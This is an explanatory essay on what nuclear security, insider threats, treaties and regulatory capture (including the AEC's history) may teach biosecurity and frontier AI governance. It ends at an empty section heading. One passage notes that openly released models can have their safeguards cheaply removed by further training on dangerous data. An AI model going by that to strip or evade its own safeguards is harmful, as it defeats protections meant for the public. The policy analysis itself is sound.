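# Lessons from nuclear security for biosecurity and advanced AI: regulatory capture, insider threats and proliferation

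## What nuclear security regulation does

Nuclear security is the protection of nuclear material, weapons and facilities against theft, sabotage and attack. Since 1945 governments have tried to keep the bomb, and the materials and knowledge needed to make it, from thieves, spies, smugglers and rival states. Plant operators, national regulators, guards and customs officers do this work, along with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Thieves have stolen uranium, spies have worked inside weapons laboratories, and some regulators have been too close to the companies they oversaw, but in eight decades no terrorist group has set off a nuclear weapon. People who work on dangerous pathogens and on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now look to this history because they too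 want to keep a dangerous capability from spreading while still allowing legitimate use.

### Why the material matters most

Every nuclear explosive needs a material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction of splitting atoms. Friess, Kütt and colleagues note in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* that the most common are highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment plants raise that share, and at 20 per cent the uranium counts as highly enriched. Plutonium forms inside reactors and must then be separated from the spent fuel.

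Both routes require large industrial plants and years of expertise. The US National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) judges such plants to be beyond any non-state group and calls acquiring enough HEU the most difficult step in making an improvised device. A group that already had the HEU might manage the rest. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), by the former IAEA security officer Sarah Case Lackner and the AI safety researcher Zaheed Kara, reaches the same view and adds that such a group could possibly build a crude device from public information. Obtaining the material is hard for states too. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann told McClatchy News, in an article on the Mahoning Matters site, that experts widely regard this as the hardest stage. His colleague Nicholas Miller said that successful states took about ten years on average for the whole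 project.

Nuclear security regulation focuses on guarding nuclear material because producing it is the one step toward a weapon that terrorists cannot manage alone, and theft would let them skip it. Keeping weapon designs secret therefore gives only limited protection against them.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates the world's stocks of fissile material each year. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts them at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) that has not been through a reactor and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. The IAEA's planning figure for a single device is 25 kilograms of HEU, so a loss too small to show in a national total could still be enough for a weapon.

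The surest way to protect weapons-usable nuclear material is to keep less of it in fewer places. According to the National Academies, 32 countries and Taiwan have given up all their highly enriched uranium (HEU), and 22 countries still hold at least a kilogram of HEU or separated plutonium. Progress has slowed since a series of nuclear security summits ended in 2016, and civilian plutonium stocks have grown. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reports that the United States ended its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium in May 2025, and that Russia formally left its plutonium disposition agreement with the United States that October.

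### Security, safety, safeguards and non-proliferation

Nuclear security and nuclear safety refer to different problems, though newspapers often use the terms interchangeably. Security concerns people who mean harm. It failed in 1992, when Leonid Smirnov, a long-serving employee of the Luch Production Association in Podolsk, Russia, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the facility. Safety concerns accidents, such as the one at Chernobyl in 1986.

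Safeguards are inspections and accounting meant to show that a state is not diverting civilian material to weapons. They are needed even where material is well guarded, because the government itself might divert it. For example, the IAEA concluded for 2024, for the first time, that all nuclear material in Morocco had remained in peaceful use. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to states or groups that lacked it. Non-proliferation is the whole effort to prevent that spread, including treaties, diplomacy, sanctions, trade restrictions and inspections. Its best-known recent failure is North Korea's acquisition of nuclear weapons.

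The boundaries matter because the fields have developed different practices. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* notes that nuclear operators routinely share lessons from safety incidents through the IAEA and an association of plant operators. Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable for security. Some of this secrecy is deliberate, since a published account of a weakness may help a thief, but it also means that managers in one country may never hear of a mistake made in another.

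### The layers of protection

Guards and barriers are the most visible layer. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, whose text appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), sorts material into three categories and sets a level of protection for each during international transport:

- Category III material needs a storage area with controlled access.
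- Category II material needs constant surveillance, by guards or electronic devices, and a physical barrier with few points of entry.
- Category I material, the most directly useful for a weapon, needs all of that, plus guards in close contact with a response force and a rule that only people of established trustworthiness may enter.

The 2005 amendment to the convention extends graded protection to domestic sites. A facility's defences must be strong enough to defeat the attacker set out in the design basis threat, the regulators' official description of whom the state expects to attack.

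Physical barriers do little to stop insiders, who are people with authorised access who steal, sabotage or leak, or help others to do so. The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats* counts remote access to computer systems as well as physical access. According to Bunn and Sagan, insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Known cases are an imperfect sample because undetected thefts cannot be studied, but they think the remaining cases fit the same pattern. Adding guards does not solve the problem either, since guards can be insiders too. In one database of insider thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, guards were responsible for 41 per cent.

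Vetting is the answer to this. A background check looks at a person's past before the employer grants access. A human reliability programme then keeps checking the health, conduct and trustworthiness of staff in sensitive posts. Many countries require much less. The National Academies cite a 2023 index of the 46 countries and Taiwan that have nuclear facilities. Of these, 25 did not require staff to report suspicious behaviour, and 31 did not require drug testing, background checks and checks of mental fitness. Even full vetting has limits, as Smirnov's case shows, because a trustworthy recruit may change after years on the job or act under threat.

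Material accounting detects thefts that guards and vetting miss. Operators measure the material they hold, record where it is and compare the records with the stock. Bunn and Sagan write that in the thefts whose circumstances remain unclear, someone took bulk material (material in loose form) without anybody noticing that it was gone. Good accounts shorten the time a theft can go unnoticed. They also support safeguards, which the IAEA says are meant to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time and to deter it through the risk of early detection.

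A national regulator, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, oversees the operators. Congress created the Commission in the 1970s when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission. A regulator writes the requirements, grants licences, inspects sites and punishes breaches. The operator keeps the main responsibility for protecting its own plant, so a lot depends on its attitude. The amended convention lists security culture, the importance that an organisation's staff and managers actually attach to security, among its principles. Yet Bunn and Sagan found that regulators in most countries, including the United States, did not require operators to take any steps to build such a culture.

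Export controls are laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Groups of supplier states coordinate the lists of what they control. The controls are mainly meant to stop governments and smugglers from building enrichment or reprocessing plants, which would let them make nuclear material instead of stealing it.

### Binding treaties and voluntary standards

No single treaty covers nuclear security, and the IAEA holds that responsibility for it rests entirely with each state. The international agreements on nuclear security differ considerably in legal force.

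The best known is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Under this binding treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise to pursue disarmament, and all parties may use nuclear energy peacefully. The parties meet every five years to review the treaty, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters afterwards that the legal obligations remain in force.

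Safeguards agreements are also binding, but some allow closer inspection than others. Under a comprehensive agreement, a state places all its nuclear material under inspection. An optional additional protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA reports that in 2024, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force and 137 of them also had the protocol. The agency could conclude that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 states. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

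Safeguards also cover only a small part of the world's plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), because most of it belongs to states that already have nuclear weapons. Based on IPFM figures, international safeguards or monitoring cover about 165 tonnes of plutonium and 8 tonnes of HEU, together less than a tenth of the world total. The plutonium figure includes 15 tonnes in Russia that American inspectors probably no longer visit, so actual coverage is likely lower.

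The physical protection convention, in force since 1987, is aimed at thieves rather than governments. Its original obligations on protecting material applied to international transport. The NTI (Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation) explains that the negotiating states regarded protection at home as their own affair. Parties must also make nuclear theft a crime, prosecute or extradite suspects, and help one another recover stolen material. Governments reconsidered the limits on protection after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and amended the convention in 2005. According to the IAEA, the amendment extends the duty of protection to civilian facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport, and adds smuggling and sabotage offences. It took effect only in May 2016, when enough states had ratified it, and had 138 parties in April 2025.

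The amendment is binding only in a limited sense. Each party must run a protection regime, but need apply the amendment's twelve principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". The amendment excludes material that a state uses or retains for military purposes, which includes most of the world's HEU. The convention provides for no inspections, and parties may opt out of its dispute-settlement procedures. NTI lists China, France, Pakistan and Russia among the many that declined to be bound by arbitration or the International Court of Justice. A government that guards its plutonium badly therefore breaches a legal duty that no outside body can enforce. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is also binding and requires every state to control nuclear materials and their export, but it too leaves the details to governments.

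The IAEA's detailed recommendations on how to protect a site are voluntary, and become legally binding only where a national regulator or an agreement between states makes them so. Its code of conduct on radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals, is a political commitment without legal force, and its teams of experts review a country's protection only when the government invites them. Countries can also fail to keep voluntary promises. Nearly two dozen pledged in 2016 to reduce their civilian HEU and report how much they held, but only two had published the quantities by the time of the National Academies report.

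### Regulatory capture

Because so much is left to national regulators, it matters whom they serve. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. It does not require bribery or even bad faith, and it can happen in several ways.

The law itself can cause trouble by giving one agency the duty to both promote an industry and police it, since strict rules then conflict with the agency's task of promotion. Principle D of the amended physical protection convention addresses this problem by asking states to ensure "effective independence" between the regulator and any body that promotes nuclear energy.

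A regulator's dependence on industry for information is harder to remove by law. The operator knows its plant, costs and guards better than any inspector, and a regulator without its own specialists may have to accept the company's account of what is feasible. The same principle is relevant here because it states that a regulator should have adequate competence, money and staff.

People also move between the regulator and the industry, which Americans call the revolving door. Officials who hope for a job in the industry may go easy on it, and former industry employees may bring its assumptions with them. They may also bring expertise that the regulator lacks, so banning such moves can make the regulator more dependent on information from companies.

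Companies weaken regulation indirectly when they persuade legislators to narrow a regulator's powers, cut its budget or write a weak statute. Even an honest regulator then enforces weak rules. A rule on the regulator's independence will not help, because the companies have influenced the legislature rather than the regulator.

All four are hard to prove. A decision that pleases industry may be correct, and the technical evidence a company supplies may be accurate. Showing capture requires evidence that the industry's influence changed the outcome and left the public worse off.

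### What biosecurity and frontier AI security protect

Biosecurity is the protection of dangerous pathogens, and the knowledge and tools to make them, from theft and misuse, while biosafety concerns accidents. US law regulates possession of certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Laboratories that hold them must control access and vet their staff, much as nuclear sites do. Knowledge is harder to control. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or enhanced traits, and the dispute over it concerns work that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. A published paper on such work may be as sensitive as the laboratory's pathogen samples.

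Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The main thing to protect from theft is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who copies them has the model, and the owner may still have it too. Developers also guard unpublished training methods and the computers that run the models. A separate task is to stop people with ordinary access from misusing a model, for instance to plan an attack. In 2025, Case Lackner and Kara brought AI developers and nuclear security specialists together to discuss that risk for nuclear sites, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Participants generally thought frontier models would help an attacker most with choosing a target and planning, by drawing conclusions from large numbers of public documents. Some doubted that the newest models of the time added much to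 what earlier software could do. For the highest-risk facilities, an attacker would probably still need to get inside.

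## How far nuclear technology resembles biology and AI

In the 1960s President John F. Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have acquired them, and one, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal, according to Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND. People who fear a similar spread of dangerous AI would like to repeat that success. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, have both proposed an international agency for AI like the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, replied that the two technologies are very different and that the model would work badly. The argument has continued since then, partly over what historical comparisons are for.

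### What researchers take from nuclear history

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025), a peace researcher at Uppsala University, surveyed the academic side of this argument. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy papers on AI that also used nuclear terms, and followed up their reference lists. She kept only studies that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear field. She excluded those that had little analysis of a nuclear case or theory, had no recommendations for AI, or were limited to arguing that existing law should cover AI weapons. This left 43 studies. The total doesn't measure how many experts accept the analogy, because these criteria favour authors who think the comparison is worth making. A short article dismissing it would rarely examine a nuclear case in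 depth.

Hatz sorts the studies into four problem areas:

- **Early development.** These studies look at the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first attempts at international control. Several ask whether scientists could have kept the discovery secret, and whether they should have.
- **International security and strategy.** This group covers technology races, deterrence between AI powers and limits on who can obtain key inputs. In one model, spending on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
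- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is the favourite model here, although most of the authors who discuss it also stress its limits. Verification is the main worry, because inspectors can measure uranium more easily than they can inspect software.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** The newest group borrows from the regulation of nuclear power and other hazardous industries. One proposal would make AI developers show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold. Others adapt nuclear liability law and incident reporting.

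Across all four areas, Hatz finds that authors use nuclear history in three ways that do not require AI to be much like a bomb. They borrow concepts, such as deterrence and strategic stability, which help them say exactly where AI differs. They look for warnings in failed policies. They also use nuclear history to widen the range of options that people will consider. In 1946, for example, the United States presented the United Nations with the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Since governments could discuss that plan seriously, a comparable proposal for AI is harder to dismiss as fantasy, although the benefit is modest because the plan failed.

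### The case against the comparison

Most critics object to a more ambitious use of the comparison, which is to copy the nuclear non-proliferation system. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reject this for three reasons in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

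AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses in almost every industry. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and weapons remain the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics. Most AI applications will probably be commercial, and many military ones will be tools such as decision support. Regulating AI as strictly as uranium would therefore affect a far larger part of the economy.

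AI also lacks an input that governments can easily withhold. Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel in nuclear materials, which works only while its members control something others can't get elsewhere. Advanced chips come closest to such an input, but Horowitz and Kahn doubt that chip controls can do more than delay proliferation, because of smuggling and foreign competition.

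Their last reason is that AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance, like that of electricity or the aircraft carrier. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes how other states treat it. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting advantage, but they consider the idea unproven. Their argument about competition between states fits terrorism less well. An attacker needs a model good enough to help with one particular attack, so AI's value to attackers may have a threshold.

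In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero (2024) reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They concede that nuclear technology and AI both depend on scarce physical inputs, but think nuclear non-proliferation benefits from a clear line between civilian and military work, which AI lacks. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, whereas an AI system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

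Several countries hold separated plutonium in civilian stocks, and civilian research reactors have long used highly enriched uranium, so it is too strong to say that separating plutonium and enriching uranium to bomb grade have no peaceful purpose. Much of the work of safeguards exists because the same plant can serve civilian and military purposes. Nuclear technology still differs from AI, but the difference is one of degree. Nuclear inspectors can at least look for particular materials and facilities, while nobody has found an equally reliable sign of a dangerous AI system.

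AI and nuclear weapons also differ in ownership. Klyman and Piliero cite a count showing that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. The first nuclear weapons belonged to governments, which could bargain with each other over their own programmes. A government that signs an AI treaty would have to make its companies comply. This difference weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons but not with nuclear power, where private companies run plants under public licences. The history of nuclear regulators may therefore be more relevant to AI than the history of arms control, although Klyman and Piliero do not say so.

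AI models are also easy to copy, whereas moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a border is slow and conspicuous. Klyman and Piliero write that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little further on dangerous data.

A capability can also spread without any copying. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the best models cost more and more to train, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. Something that takes a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. She imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors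 would then have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land.

Toner concludes that restricting access can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. She calls the delay an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it for defences such as disease monitoring and better-protected infrastructure. She argues against trying to keep a fixed level of ability from terrorists indefinitely, but is more hopeful about limiting who can build the most advanced AI systems, because that still takes enormous numbers of chips.

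Finally, people disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the destructiveness of nuclear weapons was clear after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Vermeer adds that strategists could describe a nuclear war in concrete terms, while scenarios of AI catastrophe were much less detailed and rigorous when he wrote in 2024. He doubts that speculative or ambiguous risks can support a strong international consensus. But even the shared fear of nuclear weapons did not quickly produce agreement on controlling them. The Baruch Plan failed while memories of Hiroshima were fresh, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 23 years after the bombing.

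### What a failed policy can teach

Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful. Her main example is again the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the studies she reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They infer that rivals will also reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. This argument doesn't depend on the physics of uranium, so it holds even if software is easier to copy than a bomb.

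Differences between nuclear technology and AI can be informative. Researchers who asked whether IAEA inspections would work for AI found software too hard to monitor, and some turned to computing hardware as a more promising target. An article in Lawfare examines the difficulties that the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons had with Iran, Syria and Russia, and argues that anyone who proposes an IAEA for AI must take them into account.

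Counting both similarities and differences as lessons is a good answer to critics who treat every difference as a refutation, but it also makes the analogy suspiciously hard to refute. Even a warning from nuclear history applies only if the cases are similar in some way. The lesson of the Baruch Plan, for example, holds only if governments will view a lead in AI much as the Soviet Union viewed the American nuclear monopoly.

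Hatz's argument implies a test for individual cases, though she does not state it, which is to identify what caused a nuclear success or failure and check whether the same cause exists in the other field. Causes that lie in the material, such as the difficulty of enriching uranium, will often be missing from biology and AI, while organisational causes are more likely to be present. A manager in any kind of laboratory may trust a long-serving employee too much, and any regulator may depend on a company for information.

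The cause is hard to identify, however, because, as Hatz notes, nobody can rerun history without a given policy. The treaty, American security guarantees, the cost of the bomb and luck may each have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states small, but the number alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Different models for different kinds of AI

Vermeer thinks the right comparison depends on the kind of AI. He considers only generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, and compares it with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Which comparison fits depends largely on how dangerous the AI is, how much it costs to develop, and whether it relies on physical things that governments can monitor.

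He considers a nuclear-style system plausible if AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on such physical things. An international agency could then oversee development, provided it also assured other countries of a share in the benefits to reduce their reason to build their own systems.

If the risks are minimal, he prefers the example of the internet. The US government paid for much of the early research and then left the technical standards largely to engineers and companies. This produced rapid innovation, but the government lost some control. The main standards body once refused an American request to change its protocols to make lawful surveillance easier.

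Dangerous AI that is cheap to develop is the hardest case, and Vermeer suggests genetic engineering as a possible model for it. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed to resume under restrictions, which then shaped US guidelines. The researchers were a fairly small group who agreed that the risks were real. Self-restraint proved weaker in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes. He had broken his country's rules, and colleagues who knew of the work had not stopped him. AI researchers have not reached the kind of agreement about risk that made Asilomar possible. Vermeer writes that when a group of them called for a pause in 2023, the field, including many who had signed the call, promptly ignored it.

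He uses encryption as a warning against heavy-handed control in the same situation. For years the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined users obtained it anyway, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. The rules also encouraged standards with a deliberately weak export option, which was implicated in security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023. By the late 1990s the government had lost the support of industry and academia, and it removed most of the restrictions within a few years.

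Vermeer's answer is more useful than a general yes or no, but he assumes that a given kind of AI stays in its category. Toner's point about falling costs suggests that it may not. An ability that only a few companies can afford this year would suit a nuclear-style agency, but in a few years it might be as hard to contain as encryption software. Vermeer recognizes part of this problem when he warns that control of hardware may fail if people can build dangerous models on ordinary computers. An agency designed around one dangerous ability could therefore become obsolete soon after governments agreed to create it.

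### Where biology differs

Vermeer deliberately leaves biological weapons out of his account of genetic engineering, so biosecurity needs its own comparison with nuclear technology. Unlike weapons-usable uranium, many dangerous pathogens occur in nature, and pathogens multiply. Material accounting can reveal that a kilogram of uranium is missing, but a thief could take a trace of a bacterial culture and grow more without noticeably reducing the laboratory's stock. Laboratories can count containers to check whether one is missing, but they have no real equivalent of accounting for material by weight.

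Equipment is almost as hard to control. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, that analysts had applied to biology a way of thinking designed for nuclear weapons. In her account, the material is the obstacle to making nuclear weapons, whereas the materials and machines used in biology are commercially available for legitimate work. Because these were easy to obtain, she said, the analysts wrongly concluded that biological weapons were easy to make.

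She thinks the real obstacle is tacit knowledge. Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security, explains the term in the Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down, such as in articles and textbooks. Tacit knowledge is what they learn through practice and from colleagues, and often can't put into words.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes largely from interviews that she and a colleague held with veterans of the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. One Soviet institute recruited leading virologists and had experienced weapons scientists to train them, but its staff still needed about five years to learn the work. The Americans started from nothing, and veterans told her it took about two decades before they felt they knew enough. Skill with one organism helped little with another. Some veterans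 first told her that a terrorist could easily make a biological weapon, but changed their minds when she asked them to go through the stages one by one.

Organisation matters as well as individual skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) that management and working conditions helped determine whether programmes succeeded, and that secrecy made success less likely by keeping people from sharing what they knew. The same obstacles affected South Africa's programme and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese terrorist group. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production site in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that money, recipes and equipment were not enough.

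Nuclear weapons, like biological ones, require tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites research that found a civilian physicist takes five to ten years to become a weapons physicist. A nuclear programme therefore has to acquire both material and skill, whereas for a biological programme the main barrier is skill.

Vogel found the same problem in civilian science. Her 2013 paper in a CIA journal, *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, discusses a 2002 experiment in which researchers made a synthetic polio virus. Many people feared that the published experiment would serve as a recipe. But the work depended on knowing from practice when one preparation was ready, and others without that skill failed to repeat it even with the written instructions and free access to the materials. Vogel later criticised the US advisory board that reviewed two bird flu studies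 in 2011 and 2012. The board examined the manuscripts closely but never visited the laboratories, so it could not judge how much the results depended on unwritten skill.

Other experts think the barrier is falling. Vogel also describes their view that automation and the worldwide spread of laboratories are "deskilling" biology, so that people with little training can do what once took an expert. In a 2009 strategy, the US government expected the barriers of expertise and cost to keep declining. The introduction to Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, leaves open whether her argument would still hold given newer and easier methods of gene editing.

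AI has sharpened the disagreement. George Mason University (2024) summarises Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that AI does not remove the skill barrier, because new tools create new problems that take new expertise to solve. Toner cites a 2025 statement by OpenAI that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The statement was OpenAI's interpretation of its own tests, but Toner considered it a clear enough forecast to begin preparing. The historical cases cannot settle the disagreement, because the American weapons programme ended in 1969 and the Soviet one in the early 1990s, long before a beginner could ask a machine why an experiment had failed. They are good evidence that skill used to be a serious barrier, but much weaker evidence of how serious it is now.

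If skill remains scarce, nuclear experience with people should be more useful to biosecurity than nuclear experience with materials. An outsider who steals a pathogen may not know what to do with it, while a trained employee already has access and much of the skill. Neither Vogel nor Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues this in the works discussed here, but it follows from their evidence and is a reason to look closely at how nuclear sites have handled insiders.

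The table below compares the three technologies on five properties. It combines the evidence above and is not the finding of any one author.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Biology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Yes: highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Mostly no: many pathogens occur in nature and equipment is on sale, though skill may be scarce | Partly: large numbers of advanced chips for the newest models, far fewer for older abilities |
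| Cost of copying | High: every weapon needs more material | Low for the organism, higher for the skill to use it | Very low once someone has the weights, though running the model still takes computing power |
| Detectability | Fairly high: large plants, measurable materials, test explosions | Low: weapons work can resemble ordinary research | Low for software, higher for large computing centres |
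| Ownership | States own the weapons; private companies run many power plants | Universities, companies and governments | Mainly private companies |
| Agreement on the threat | Broad since 1945, with lasting disputes over remedies | Broad on banning weapons, weak on how easily terrorists could make them | Weak: experts dispute both the scale and the kind of danger |

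## Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a virtual monopoly of nuclear technology and put a single agency, the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of it. The law dealt mainly with weapons and secrecy and left no room for commercial nuclear power. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) traces how the AEC came to both promote and regulate a private industry. Walker and Wellock wrote as staff historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory role, so they are not neutral about the AEC, though they record a good deal in its favour.

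### One agency with two duties

By 1954 American officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian reactors. The country had no urgent need for more electricity, but officials wanted to protect its reputation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and directed the AEC both to encourage them and to protect the public from radiation. The AEC also kept its weapons work. Walker and Wellock judge that these functions were hard to separate but proved incompatible in one agency.

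The companies hesitated because they expected nuclear plants to cost much more than coal plants, many engineering questions were still open, and private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. The AEC therefore offered them research in government laboratories, subsidies, and seven years' free use of nuclear fuel. Democrats on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, thought even this was too slow. In 1956 two of them proposed a bill for the government to build six pilot plants itself, which narrowly failed. The AEC needed to show progress, and its commissioners worried about strict rules. One of them, Willard Libby, said in 1955 that the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill nuclear power at birth.

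This history only loosely fits the usual idea of regulatory capture, because the AEC was serving a national programme that the industry had to be persuaded to join. That difference may not have mattered much to people living near a proposed reactor.

### The Detroit reactor

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it uses. The site was on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), reported privately that it had too little information to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

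That June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was defending the agency's budget before a House committee. To show that industry was making progress, he mentioned that the utilities would break ground on 8 August and that he intended to be there. His agency was still deciding whether to give them a permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the panel's doubts. The AEC then offered the Joint Committee the panel's report only if the committee would keep it confidential, and refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy.

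On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one. They called it "conditional", meaning that the utilities had to settle the safety questions before operating the reactor. The AEC's own staff had been more optimistic than the panel because the utilities had promised to run further tests. But Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit at that stage, and said that waiting might delay a very important programme. This is unusually direct evidence of a regulator's motives, because Vance gave the promotional goal as a reason for relaxing the usual safety test.

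The Joint Committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, asked his staff whether separate agencies should handle promotion and regulation. They advised against it for the time being, mainly because they thought it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. In 1957 Congress chose smaller reforms. It established the ACRS in law, made its reports on licence applications public, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC opposed the reforms but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted, the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government accident cover to the $60 million that private insurers offered for each reactor.

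### The road to the split

The most damaging dispute concerned the emergency systems meant to flood a reactor with water if it loses its normal coolant. The AEC had been moving money from safety research on ordinary reactors to work on fast breeders, despite complaints from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and its own regulatory staff. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small electrically heated model. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected more. Steam pressure kept the new water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break.

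The tests cast doubt on the calculations that engineers had used to show that the real systems would work. They did not prove that those systems would fail, because the model's core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and water flowed through it differently. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld them from the Joint Committee. Utilities were pressing for faster licences at the time, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder programme.

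In June 1971 the AEC issued interim standards for emergency cooling. It had decided to do so before its own task force finished studying the problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, called the standards vague and meaningless. Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of these doubts.

Other charges against the AEC were weaker. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at a laboratory it funded, estimated that if everyone in the country received the radiation dose the AEC permitted, there would be 17,000 extra cancers a year, a figure they later revised to 32,000. Most radiation specialists sided with the AEC, which pointed out that the whole population could not receive a dose calculated for someone standing at a plant's boundary. The AEC also refused to regulate the warm water that plants discharged into rivers,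 arguing that the law covered only radiation, and the courts agreed. But it opposed bills that would have given it this power unless they also applied the same rules to coal plants, because it feared that nuclear power would lose business.

In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". Walker and Wellock credit the AEC with careful early rules and frankness about the possibility of accidents. By 1971, though, its eagerness to promote nuclear power had damaged public support for the technology, and many people no longer believed the agency's assurances, including some that were correct.

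President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The act divided the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which both opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC and the department both survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

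### What the split left in place

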